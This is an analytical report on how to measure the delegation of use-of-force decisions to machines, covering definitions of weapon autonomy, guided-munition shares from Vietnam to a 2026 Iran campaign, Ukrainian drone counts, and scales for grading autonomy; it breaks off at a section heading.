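# Measuring how much decision-making militaries have delegated to machines

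## What it means to delegate a decision to use force

Armed forces delegate a decision to use force when they let a machine make a choice that a person would otherwise make. The practice is older than computers. A landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, and the soldier who buried it no longer controls who that is. Since the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find enemy radars by their emissions and destroy them. Image-recognition software now lets weapons look for more kinds of targets, and other software searches surveillance data and proposes targets for officers to approve. Governments, humanitarian organisations and researchers disagree about how much delegation to permit, and they have little reliable information about its current extent.

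Delegation is hard to count because it depends on who or what made each decision, and when. An army can buy ten thousand drones and have a pilot control each one, while another can buy nothing and let its existing drones pick their own targets by changing a setting and an order. Any measurement therefore has to start from the separate choices that make up an attack rather than from the weapon.

### The choices inside one attack

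A decision to use force involves at least five choices: what class of thing may be hit, where and when it may be hit, which particular object to target, whether to fire at it, and whether to call the strike off. Different people can make these choices hours or years apart, and a machine can take over one of them without taking over the others.

A person chooses the class of target when a commander orders a unit to attack tanks but not trucks, or when an engineer builds a weapon that reacts only to tanks. In a sensor-based weapon, the class takes the form of a target profile, the sensor pattern or class of object that the weapon is set to recognise and attack. Existing profiles are based on weight, heat, sound or radar signature, according to *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper by Article 36, a British group that scrutinises new weapons. A machine would choose the class only if it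 built or altered its own profile after launch. Article 36 wants the law to forbid that because a commander could not judge beforehand what such a weapon would strike.

People can specify the place and time of an attack precisely or loosely. A gunner who shells a crossroads chooses a single point and, to within seconds, the time. A commander who sends a weapon to search a valley for two hours chooses only the area and the period, and the weapon's sensors determine where and when it strikes within those limits.

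Target selection means choosing the particular object to attack, such as one tank rather than the one beside it. Most definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on whether a person or a machine does this. A person selects a target by marking it on a screen, pointing a laser at it or entering the coordinates of a building. A machine selects a target when the match between its sensor readings and its target profile determines which of several candidates is hit. The machine doesn't have to weigh reasons. A pressure plate selects a target in this sense because the outcome depends on the device and its surroundings, and no person determined it in advance.

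The distinction between an object and a class can be unclear. Under the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons (DoD, 2023), an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The formation scatters before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it, it is unclear whether anybody selected those tanks.

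The decision to fire is separate from the choice of target. A drone may find an object and lock on to it, then wait for a person to press a button. In other cases, an operator picks the target and a computer determines when to release the weapon. A person can abort an attack only with a working link to the weapon and enough time to use it. Some participants in the international debate have suggested that a machine could also make the decision to abort, for example by holding fire when it detects an ambulance. Article 36 objects that the law presumes people and objects to be civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, and that such a device would push civilians to make themselves recognisable.

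### Four weapons compared

The table shows who, or what, makes each choice in four simple cases.

| Choice | Piloted drone | Bomb sent to coordinates | Landmine | Drone told to find any vehicle of one type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class of thing | Commander and pilot | Planner | Designer, and the soldier who lays it | Commander, through the target profile |
| Where and when | Pilot | Planner and aircrew | Soldier fixes the place, the mine's trigger fixes the time | Commander sets area and period, drone fixes point and moment |
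| Particular object | Pilot | Planner, by its position | Mine | Drone |
| Whether to fire | Pilot | Aircrew | Mine | Drone |
| Whether to abort | Pilot, until the last seconds | Aircrew, until release | Nobody | Nobody, unless a link lets an operator step in |

These cases help distinguish four ideas that public debate tends to confuse. Remote control concerns where the person is. A drone pilot may sit in another country and still make every choice in the table. Automation means that a machine carries out a task without continuous human effort. The bomb, if it is a guided munition (one that corrects its course after release), is heavily automated because it calculates its own position and steers itself. But it still goes to the place a person chose, and if the intelligence was wrong, it hits the wrong thing there.

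Autonomy is a machine's capacity to direct itself in some function. It comes in degrees, and a weapon can have a good deal of it in navigation and none in target selection. A common example is terminal guidance, in which the weapon steers itself over the last stretch of flight towards a target that a person has already chosen. Just Security notes that earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue such a target after losing the radio link, though a person flew them for most of the way. Some governments distinguish "automatic" weapons, which they regard as more predictable, from "autonomous" ones. Predictability matters to a commander, but calling a weapon "automatic" does not change whether a person or the machine selects the target.

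Delegating a decision means handing it over, which people do among themselves all the time. Under mission command, which *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces to the Prussian army, a commander states the aim and limits of an operation and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. When a general lets a captain pick which bridge to blow up, a person still makes the choice. When a military uses a landmine or a vehicle-hunting drone, it leaves the choice of the particular object to a device.

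The landmine is the least sophisticated of the four weapons, but it ranks at or near the top for delegation, above a satellite-guided bomb that costs far more. Any measure that treats modern equipment as a sign of delegation will therefore get this ranking wrong.

It is more useful to compare attacks by when the last human choice was made, meaning the final point before impact when a person settled what the weapon would hit, and by how specific that choice was. For the piloted drone, the choice comes seconds before impact and concerns one object. For the mine, it comes when the soldier buries it, perhaps years earlier, and covers only a place and a crude class of object. For the vehicle-hunting drone, it comes at launch and covers a type of target, an area and a period. An early choice can still be specific, as with a cruise missile that may fly for an hour after a person has chosen a single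 building as its target.

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) warn that autonomy puts more distance in time, space and understanding between a human decision to use force and its consequences. This distance has legal consequences. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon must judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area where it operates and for as long as it stays active.

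### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the loop

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The ICRC and DoD define it in nearly the same words, and the vehicle-hunting drone meets both definitions. Russia's V2U, fielded in February 2025, may be a real example. It is a loitering munition, a one-way attack drone that can wait over an area before striking. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator involved. Most autonomous weapons in service have narrower uses. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use them against incoming missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always with an operator who can intervene.

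Whether mines count as autonomous weapons depends on the scope of the definition. The ICRC regards them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, while DoD excludes them from its directive. Two analysts counting the same arsenal could therefore differ by its entire stock of mines.

People also disagree about whether such weapons decide anything. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, writes in its briefing *Targeting people* (2023) that an algorithm "makes the decision for the machine to use force". The ICRC answers that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. Both are describing the same process, but the campaigners mean the choice of which particular object to strike and when to fire, while the ICRC means the decision to activate the weapon, which it stresses because legal responsibility has to rest with people. Once these choices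 are listed separately, little factual disagreement remains. Delegating a choice to a machine does not by itself free anyone from responsibility for it.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or proposes targets for a person to approve. It does not fire weapons, and the ICRC treats it as a separate subject from autonomous weapons. In *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, the military news site Task & Purpose quotes David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, who distinguishes AI that supports the steps leading to a strike from AI that controls them. This distinction is clear when an analyst studies each proposal and rejects many, but much less clear when the software has narrowed thousands of objects to a short list and the person accepts whatever is on it. In that case, the machine may in effect have selected the targets, even though a human approved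 every strike.

The phrases about a "loop" describe a person's role in relation to the machine. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot strike until a person approves the target. With a human on the loop, it proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts with nobody able to intervene. The phrases are popular but loose. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the earlier version of the US policy directive did not contain the words "human in the loop". The phrases also cover only the choices to fire and to abort, so someone can be in the loop for a strike on a target that software found, identified and placed at the head of a queue.

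### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners have tried to close that gap with the phrase "meaningful human control", which means more than having a person present but has no agreed definition. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, gives a representative account, in which the person must understand how the system is behaving, be able to follow it as it operates and correct it if it errs, and answer for the outcome. Boulanin and colleagues also count limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration as forms of control, along with keeping civilians out of the place where it operates. A force could therefore have considerable control over a weapon that nobody is watching, provided it has restricted the weapon tightly enough beforehand.

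Arthur Holland Michel, who writes on military technology, argues in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (2026) that the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" has done harm. Some governments and campaigners take it to require a person to fire the weapon, while others count the work of an engineer who coded the targeting software years earlier as part of the control. Holland Michel thinks a term this loose cannot support an international agreement, and that years of argument have only made it vaguer. He also objects that the term is passive, because a force can meet it by installing an off switch and naming a responsible officer, without requiring anyone to think about a given strike. He would prefer "mindful" human control, under which the user is present, undistracted and aware of what might be skewing their own judgement.

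Hepworth and colleagues also criticise the phrase "meaningful human control", from a military perspective. They think it assumes that machines have little ability and that officers micromanage them. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, modelled on the way a commander directs subordinates. They report that the UN expert group on autonomous weapons has also moved to a different phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

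Holland Michel's charge of vagueness is hard to answer for anyone who wants to measure delegation. If one government counts the programmer's work as control and another does not, their declarations cannot be added up. Mindfulness, the proposed replacement, only partly helps. Holland Michel calls it a measurable standard and suggests that investigators ask whether a user was attentive or trusted the machine uncritically. Those are good questions after a disaster, if investigators can interview the operator, but an outsider studying an ordinary week of strikes is more likely to learn whether the machine had an off switch than whether anyone was paying attention.

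### What a weapon can do, what its users may do, and what they did

Even with settled definitions, calling a weapon "autonomous" may refer to its capability, the permission its users have, or its use in a particular attack. These can differ for the same weapon, as with the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. According to Just Security, an Altius can carry out an entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". Yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the drone has identified a possible target, the operator must make the final decision on whether to attack. An analyst would therefore record an autonomous weapon if working from the technical description, but a human in the loop if working from the operating procedure.

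Neither document shows what happened on a given day. In 2021 a UN report described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters in Libya, with no data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone had selected its own targets. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator performs the drone's precision strikes. The missing link is consistent with both accounts, because an operator could have marked a target before the connection ended. Classifying the attack would require knowing what the operator had chosen by then. Capability limits what could have happened, and permission makes some possibilities more likely, though soldiers under pressure may switch on a mode that their orders forbid.

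### Proxies and validity

Direct evidence of that kind is scarce, so researchers use proxies. A proxy is something easy to count that stands in for what they want to measure, and it is valid to the extent that it tracks that thing.

A landmine's designer wants it to react to enemy soldiers, but its buried spring can register only weight. According to Article 36, a common setting is anything above 10 kilograms. On a fenced strip where only enemy soldiers walk, weight is a fairly valid stand-in for "enemy soldier". On the path to a village well, the same spring at the same setting responds to farmers, children and goats, so weight is a far less valid stand-in there.

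The number of drones an army owns is a proxy for delegation only while the share of drones that pick their own targets stays roughly constant. If an army replaces its piloted drones with an equal number that pick their own targets, it delegates more decisions but the number of drones stays the same.

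## What counts of guided weapons and drones show

Air forces counted guided bombs long before anyone counted drones. The guided share is the percentage of bombs and missiles released in an air campaign that are guided. It has risen from almost zero in Vietnam to almost 100 percent today, and drone production in Ukraine and Russia has grown even faster. Whether either trend measures delegation depends on what a person had already decided by the time each weapon was on its way, so the increases alone don't show that machines are taking over the fighting.

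### The guided share from Vietnam to Iran

About 0.2% of the bombs that US forces used in Vietnam were guided, and about 9% of those they used in the 1991 Gulf War, according to a 1996 speech by Sheila Widnall, then secretary of the US Air Force, reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine. *Presisjonsstyrte våpen i de senere års konflikter* (Malerud and Kalsrud, 2004), a Norwegian Defence Research Establishment review of the open literature on four campaigns, gives the most consistent figures from 1991 onward. It puts the guided share at 7 to 8% in 1991, 30% in Kosovo in 1999, 60% in Afghanistan and 70% in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

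Nearly all the weapons used in the campaign against ISIS, which began in 2014, were guided. AFCENT, the US air command for the Middle East, put the share at 99% of the weapons deployed in its region. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted a US general who said "almost 100 percent" of the weapons in that fight were laser- or GPS-guided.

The latest large air campaign is the US and Israeli war against Iran in 2026. *Over 5000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026), from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, puts the total at 5,197 munitions, but that figure does not show what share was guided. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, gave a better clue on the fifth day, when he announced that US aircraft would switch to GPS- and laser-guided gravity bombs to spare scarce weapons. FlightGlobal quoted him as claiming "a nearly unlimited stockpile" of these bombs. If even the cheap fallback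 is guided, the American share is presumably still near 100%.

The guided share has reached 99 percent and can hardly rise further, so it would have stayed the same if American commanders had handed target selection to machines at any point in the past decade.

The earlier rise in the guided share of munitions did not track delegation either. In the three-week NATO bombing of Bosnian Serb forces in 1995, 708 of the 1,026 munitions released were guided, or 69%, several times the 1991 share. General Michael Ryan, who oversaw the campaign, thought it his duty to choose the aim points personally, and told the magazine that the number, 338, was manageable. The guided share therefore rose sharply in a campaign where one senior officer controlled target selection unusually closely. The two are connected, because choosing an exact aim point is worth a general's time only if the bomb is likely to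 hit it.

### Why figures for Kosovo run from 30% to 98%

Figures for guided weapons' share in each war look consistent only when one institute compiles them. For the Kosovo war of 1999, Tirpak (2000), *The State of Precision Engagement*, gave 35%, while the Christian Science Monitor's *'Smart bombs' move to center stage in US arsenal* gave 98%. Pentagon officials told reporters on the twentieth day of the campaign that the share was nearly 100%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Almost All U.S. Airstrikes Involve ‘Smart’ Bombs*. The figures differ mostly because they are shares of different totals.

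Timing accounts for most of the gap. Tirpak explains that NATO used guided weapons almost exclusively in the early weeks, before large bombers arrived with many unguided ones. NATO released about 23,000 munitions in all. Suppose that 98% of the first 5,000, or 4,900, were guided. A final share of 35% means roughly 8,050 guided weapons over the whole war, which leaves 3,150 among the remaining 18,000, or 17.5%. An accurate count would then have given 98% after the first 5,000 munitions and 35% at the end of the war.

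The guided share also depends on whose planes are counted, and the 98% covers only American ones. For Bosnia, Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the share at over 90% for US forces and over 60% for NATO as a whole. Allied air forces that lacked guided weapons attacked targets there where a miss was less likely to hurt civilians.

But nationality can't explain the Kosovo gap. If 98% of American weapons had been guided throughout the war, and the allies had dropped no guided weapons, American aircraft could have released only about 36% of the total (0.35 divided by 0.98). Yet the heavy bombers that dropped unguided weapons in bulk were American. The 98% is almost certainly a figure from the opening weeks, which the newspaper printed in 2003 without its date. The same article's 70% for Iraq was a forecast made as that war began, though it happens to match the Norwegian figure for the result.

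Counts also use different units. Pentagon officials spoke of the guided share of strikes in Kosovo, while Tirpak counted weapons. A bomber that drops forty unguided bombs on one depot carries out one strike but adds forty to a count of weapons, so counting strikes will usually give a higher guided share.

Finally, people disagree about which weapons count as precise. Tirpak notes that the Air Force classed the JDAM, a bomb with a satellite-guidance kit on its tail, as "near-precision", while its planners treated it as a precision weapon. NATO used 656 JDAMs in Kosovo, so counting them as precise raises the precision share by nearly three percentage points. The problem returned in 2026, when Middle East Eye's *US shifting from precision munitions to 2,000-pound bombs in Iran war* (2026) reported the same announcement by Hegseth that FlightGlobal did. Someone coding the war from that headline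 would record a fall in the guided share, but would record no change if they used Hegseth's own words.

### A worked example from Desert Storm

Operation Desert Storm, the 1991 air campaign, is the best case for doing the calculation by hand, because US government auditors published the full weapons expenditure. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) gives these totals for US forces, including the build-up before the war. The percentages are calculated from the totals and rounded.

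| Munition | Number used | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided bombs | 210,004 | 92.4% |
| Guided bombs | 9,342 | 4.1% |
| Air-to-surface guided missiles | 5,448 | 2.4% |
| Anti-radiation missiles | 2,039 | 0.9% |
| Cruise missiles | 332 | 0.1% |
| All munitions | 227,165 | 100% |

The four guided rows add up to 17,161, which is 7.6% of 227,165. This is within the Norwegian range of 7 to 8% and slightly below the 9% that Widnall, Tirpak and the Los Angeles Times give. It is far above the 2% that Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's top weapons official, gave in a 1996 speech quoted in the same magazine article as Widnall's. No obvious way of adding up the guided rows produces a figure that low.

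The share changes with the denominator. Guided bombs made up 4.3% of all bombs, but guided weapons accounted for 84% of the munitions' $2.7 billion cost. The total also isn't strictly air-delivered, since GAO included 297 Tomahawk cruise missiles that the navy fired from ships and submarines.

None of these percentages is a share of delegated decisions. Getting closer to that share requires going through the rows and asking what the crew had decided for each kind of weapon.

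Nearly all the guided bombs, 9,271 of 9,342, were laser-guided. Such a bomb steers towards a spot of reflected laser light, which a person on the aircraft, on another aircraft or on the ground keeps on the target until impact. That person can still divert the bomb after release, which is impossible with an unguided bomb. Tirpak reports that crews in Kosovo deliberately steered some weapons off course when they noticed civilians in the target area at the last moment. Replacing unguided bombs with laser-guided ones therefore moves the last human choice from the moment of release to the final seconds of the fall. It leaves less to chance without delegating any more of the target selection to the machine.

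A JDAM is a satellite-guided bomb that flies to set coordinates, so the crew cannot redirect it after release. An air force that switches from laser to satellite guidance therefore loses some of its ability to abort strikes, even though the guided share of its bombs stays the same.

Most of the air-to-surface missiles in the table were Mavericks. Before launch, the pilot locks the missile's seeker on to one object, which the missile then follows. This is an early form of terminal guidance. Cruise missiles go to a place that planners have chosen. In all these rows a person picked the object or position, so the only guided weapons in the table that could select a target themselves were the 2,039 anti-radiation missiles, less than 1% of the total.

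### One missile, different degrees of delegation

An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar emissions, as the Harpy drone does. How much the missile decides depends on how the crew fires it, and the American HARM can be fired in more than one way.

In one mode, the crew's instruments show a particular radar transmitting, perhaps because it is tracking their aircraft. The crew assigns that signal to the missile and fires. The last human choice is then to attack that one radar, seconds or at most a few minutes before impact, and the missile does little more than a Maverick does.

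In another, the crew launches the missile towards a place where they expect an air-defence radar, before the radar has begun to transmit. In flight, the missile searches for a signal of a type on its list and steers towards it. The crew has chosen a class of target, a rough area and a short period. If two radars of the right type switch on, the seeker's reading determines which one is hit. In terms of which choices are left to the machine, this is much closer to the drone told to find any vehicle of one type.

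Accounts of real operations seldom make clear which mode crews used. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the plan for the first night over Bosnia, in which navy fighters would launch decoys to get Serb crews to switch on their radars, and fighters behind them would fire a barrage of HARMs at the batteries. It says the tactic had worked brilliantly in the Gulf War. This description fits equally well whether each missile had an assigned radar or was sent to find one. Guided weapons that selected their own target made up somewhere between none and 0.9% of the munitions used in 1991, and no narrower estimate is possible. A squadron could have moved from one end of that range to the other by changing its procedure, while firing the same number of missiles.

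A weapon's payload can matter as much as its mode in determining how much decision-making is delegated to it. Tirpak describes the JSOW, a glide bomb that flies to preset coordinates. The US Air Force planned to buy about 3,000 of a version that scatters small bombs over the spot, and slightly more of a version whose warheads fire down at individual vehicles in a column. The second version leaves the choice of vehicle to its sensors, but a count of guided weapons records each version as one JSOW.

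Some weapons counted as unguided also involve delegation. GAO's detailed list of unguided weapons includes 1,314 canisters of two types, the CBU-78 and CBU-89, which open in the air and scatter landmines. Each canister holds dozens of mines, so US aircraft laid tens of thousands of them, each designed to detonate without a person choosing the victim. The mines outnumbered all the guided weapons used in the campaign. If the guided share had risen because the US gave up such canisters, the rise would have meant less delegation.

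### Counting drones

The drone figures from Ukraine are larger and newer but have the same weakness. Most cover FPV (first-person view) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies into a target using video from an onboard camera. Ukraine's forces expected to receive three million of them in 2025, nearly two and a half times as many as the year before, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025).

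Published numbers for 2026 differ because they measure different things. Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* reports planned output of all kinds of drones, and TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* gives a later and higher plan. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine puts the country's capacity at more than eight million FPV drones a year, which is what factories could make if they had the orders. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones* reports an estimate by Ukraine's General Staff that Russia plans more than seven million FPV drones in 2026, three million more than in 2025.

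Records of use are closer to the fighting. Ukrainian drones made 819,737 video-confirmed strikes in 2025, according to official figures in Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). Official totals in Averre's *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (2026) rose from about 105,800 hits in January 2026 to 257,264 in October, and passed two million for the year by mid-November. Troops upload footage of each strike to DELTA, the Ukrainian battle-management system, and specialists check it. According to Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026), former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that drones now account for 95% of battlefield strikes.

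For a wartime record this is unusually good evidence about how much of the killing drones do. It doesn't reveal who chose the targets.

We can learn about delegation from drone counts only if we sort the drones by how they reach their targets. Pilots control most FPV drones by radio, which can be jammed. To avoid jamming, some drones instead carry the signal through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Euromaidan Press had earlier put the proportion at around 15% for Ukraine overall and at 30 to 50% of FPV drones in some Russian units.

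The cable keeps the pilot in control until impact. The other main remedy for jamming is software that lets the drone finish its flight without a link. Electronic warfare therefore pushes armies towards more human control in some drones and more machine control in others, but production figures count a drone of either kind as one unit.

Long-range drones form a separate group. Like slow cruise missiles, they usually fly to coordinates that planners load before launch. Ukraine was making about 300 a day in August 2026 and aimed for 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). A rate of 300 a day is about 110,000 a year, under 2% of a planned output of seven million drones.

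Some weapons in this group are becoming more autonomous. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that on 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. Some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. It is not publicly known how many of these Russia has built or how often it lets them choose targets. Kryzhanivska also cites analysts who warn that recent daytime attacks with jet-powered drones, which are more efficient at night, serve to train and calibrate such systems. Observers on the ground may be unable to tell a drone following coordinates from one searching for a target.

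The table sorts the main types by the last human choice, and shows which of them a count of machine-vision equipment would pick up.

| Type of drone | Last human choice | In a count of machine-vision modules? |
|---|---|---|
| Piloted by radio | One object, seconds before impact | No |
| Piloted by fibre-optic cable | One object, seconds before impact | No |
| Preprogrammed | One set of coordinates, before launch | Only if it also carries a camera-based system |
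| Fitted with terminal guidance | One object, when the pilot locks on to it | Yes |
| Self-selecting by camera | A class of object, an area and a period, at launch | Yes |

### Why a count of machine-vision modules also misleads

One possible refinement is to count only drones with image-recognition equipment. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the American Institute for the Study of War, explains that this equipment typically lets a drone store the image of a target and stay locked on to it, even if the target moves. Engineers developed it largely because jamming made drones lose their signal before they reached their targets.

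The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics had sold more than 15,000 units of its targeting software as of 2024, The Christian Science Monitor reported from a Reuters interview. Ukraine said at the time that it could produce four million drones a year, so the company's total sales equalled less than 0.4% of annual capacity. The field has since grown, and the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Smart weapons* counts more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use and more than 200 Ukrainian companies making AI-enabled drones. These counts don't show how many drones carry such systems, because one product may equip ten drones or a hundred thousand.

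The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine has also published a measure of use, reporting in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* (September 2026) that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. The increase is hard to interpret without the starting number. A tenfold rise from 100 such strikes in January would give 1,000, or 0.4% of the hits in a month with 250,000, while the same rise from 2,000 would give 20,000, or 8%.

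Even an exact figure would not measure how many decisions had been delegated. NORDA's software provides terminal guidance, so the pilot still selects the target, only a little earlier than a pilot with an unbroken link would. The software then takes over the steering, and the pilot can no longer turn the drone away at the end. If an army fitted such modules to a million drones and its pilots still chose every target, the module count would rise by a million without machines choosing any targets.

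However, similar equipment can do more. In the trials that the ministry described, organised with the state technology programme Brave1, each drone had to fly two kilometres, acquire a moving target more than 500 metres away and hit it after the pilot had let go of the controller. LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports that six of the seven companies passed, with at least two hits in three attempts. A drone that follows the vehicle it was shown and a drone that attacks any vehicle it sees will behave the same way on a test range with one moving vehicle, but they may behave differently on a road with a tank, an ambulance and a farm truck. The ministry maintains that a human still decides whether to strike.

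Software can also affect the choice before a pilot makes it. A soldier in Martyshchenko's report *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it") says that a pilot may not see a target that the AI has already spotted from a kilometre away and marked with a box. A count of modules is the same whether the pilot studies the box before deciding, accepts whatever appears in it, or flies a drone that attacks without waiting for a decision.

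Tallies that require video will tend to miss the strikes that relied most on autonomous guidance, unless a second drone is filming. Drones need this guidance most where the link to the operator is likely to fail, and when it fails, the footage may end before the impact. NORDA's chief operating officer said that the company could not always confirm strikes visually because of heavy jamming around valuable targets.

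### What the counts are good for

The people who compile these numbers mostly had purposes other than measuring delegation. GAO's auditors wanted to know whether expensive weapons had been worth their price, FPRI wanted to know how fast the United States was using up its stocks, and Ukraine uses verified hits to learn which equipment works. A count of equipment is appropriate for those purposes.

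Counting guided weapons also has advantages for the study of delegation. Armed forces already count munitions in order to reorder them, so the data cost little to obtain. Data on the guided share of munitions go back to the Vietnam War, further than any record of who chose each target. Long series also help researchers date changes in equipment, such as the spread of satellite guidance after 1999, which they can then examine more closely.

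Above all, a sufficiently detailed count can set an upper limit on how many weapons could be selecting targets. A drone without a seeker or any recognition software can't pick out a vehicle, whatever its orders are. In 1991 no more than 0.9% of US air munitions were guided weapons that could choose between radars, and that limit holds even though nobody recorded the firing modes. A full inventory of drones' cameras, processors and software would likewise show how many could be selecting targets now, and how many more could do so after a software update. This is the best argument for continuing to count hardware, because militaries can update a whole fleet much faster than they can build one.

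The limit is informative only while it is low. Ukraine's defence ministry aims to equip every drone on the front line with computer vision and AI. Once it succeeds, the share of drones with such equipment will be 100% whether pilots choose all of the targets or none of them. The share of weapons that are guided has similarly been near 100% since the war against ISIS.

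## Scales for grading a weapon's autonomy

A hardware inventory cannot distinguish a drone whose pilot marks every target from an identical drone that finds and attacks targets on its own. Grading schemes address that difference by placing a weapon, or the way people use it, on a scale from fully manual to fully autonomous. Engineers wrote the oldest schemes for submersibles and aircraft, and defence ministries and ethicists have since written their own.

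### Ten levels of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the best-known scale in 1978. Their report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, was about how an operator and a computer could divide the work of running an underwater vehicle. The table paraphrases their ten levels. The right-hand column, which is not theirs, applies each level to a drone attack.

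| Level | Division of work | In a drone attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person does the whole job up to the point of handing it over for execution | Pilot finds and marks a vehicle, drone flies into it |
| 2 | Computer helps by working out the options | Software marks every vehicle in view |
| 3 | Computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow | Software highlights one vehicle |
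| 4 | Computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | Software picks a vehicle, pilot flies the attack or declines |
| 5 | Computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Drone attacks after the pilot presses a button |
| 6 | Computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | Drone attacks unless the pilot cancels |
| 7 | Computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards | Drone attacks and sends a report |
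| 8 | As 7, but reports only if asked | Drone attacks and stores a report |
| 9 | As 7, but the computer determines whether to report | Drone attacks and sends only what its software flags |
| 10 | Computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report | Software also settles whether any attack takes place |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for delegation, because a pilot who does nothing prevents the attack at level 5 but allows it at level 6. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards. That difference matters to someone supervising a submersible that still has work to do, but much less to someone who has launched a one-way munition, because the last human choice is the same at all three levels.

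### Grading four functions separately

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000) pointed out in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* that the ten levels mainly describe the choice of an action. Computers also collect information, interpret it and carry actions out, so the researchers proposed grading these four functions separately, each from low to high.

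Information acquisition is the gathering of data. At a low level, a machine sweeps a sensor in a set pattern. At a higher level it highlights some of the incoming data, and at a still higher level it shows the operator only the data it has selected. Information analysis means drawing conclusions from the data, which can be as simple as extending an aircraft's track a few minutes ahead or as demanding as merging many readings into one estimate. Decision selection is the choice of what to do, and here the ten levels still apply, slightly reworded. Action implementation is the physical work of carrying out that choice. The paper gives the example of photocopying, where some users sort the pages by hand and others have a machine that sorts, collates and staples them.

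A satellite-guided bomb scores high on implementation and low on decision selection, a combination that a single grade can't show. Terminal guidance raises the implementation grade. Software that draws boxes around vehicles on a pilot's screen raises the grades for acquisition and analysis, but the pilot still chooses the target.

Parasuraman and colleagues wrote for designers, including those who build air traffic control systems. They advised designers to choose a level of automation for each function by considering first how it would affect the operator's workload, awareness and skill, then how reliable the automation was and how serious the consequences of an error would be. They were wary of high levels of automation in decision selection where errors are dangerous. Such grades help a designer compare versions of one system, which is easier than comparing thousands of weapons belonging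 to different armies.

### The case against levels

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, rejected levels of autonomy in 2012. In its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, the board argued that levels direct attention to the computer, even though results depend on how the computer and its operator work together. A machine can also be at several levels at once, because it may run one function alone while a person controls another, and this division of work can change during a mission. The board wanted designers to record who makes which decisions at each stage of a mission, for each user from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander.

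In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) also object that different writers' levels rarely match, so a weapon at level 4 on one list might be at level 7 on another. They replace the single scale with three independent dimensions.

Scharre and Horowitz distinguish three dimensions of autonomy. The first is the relationship between person and machine, which they describe in terms of whether the person is in, on or out of the loop. The second is the machine's complexity. People tend to call a tripwire "automatic", a programmable thermostat "automated" and a robot that has taught itself to walk "autonomous", though there are no clear boundaries between these words. The third is the task. Scharre and Horowitz compare a landmine with a toaster. Both work by a simple mechanical switch, and nobody is in the loop once either is running, but the landmine's task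 makes it far more dangerous.

Complexity is easy to confuse with delegation, but a better image-recognition chip makes a drone more complex even if its pilot keeps every choice.

Michael Horowitz has since returned to a single spectrum, but only for the task of selecting and attacking targets. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, he and Lauren Kahn propose grading a weapon's autonomy by how much discretion it has in that task, instead of asking whether it is autonomous. They add that this depends on how people use the weapon as well as on its technology, so a weapon has no fixed place on the spectrum.

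### The line in the American directive

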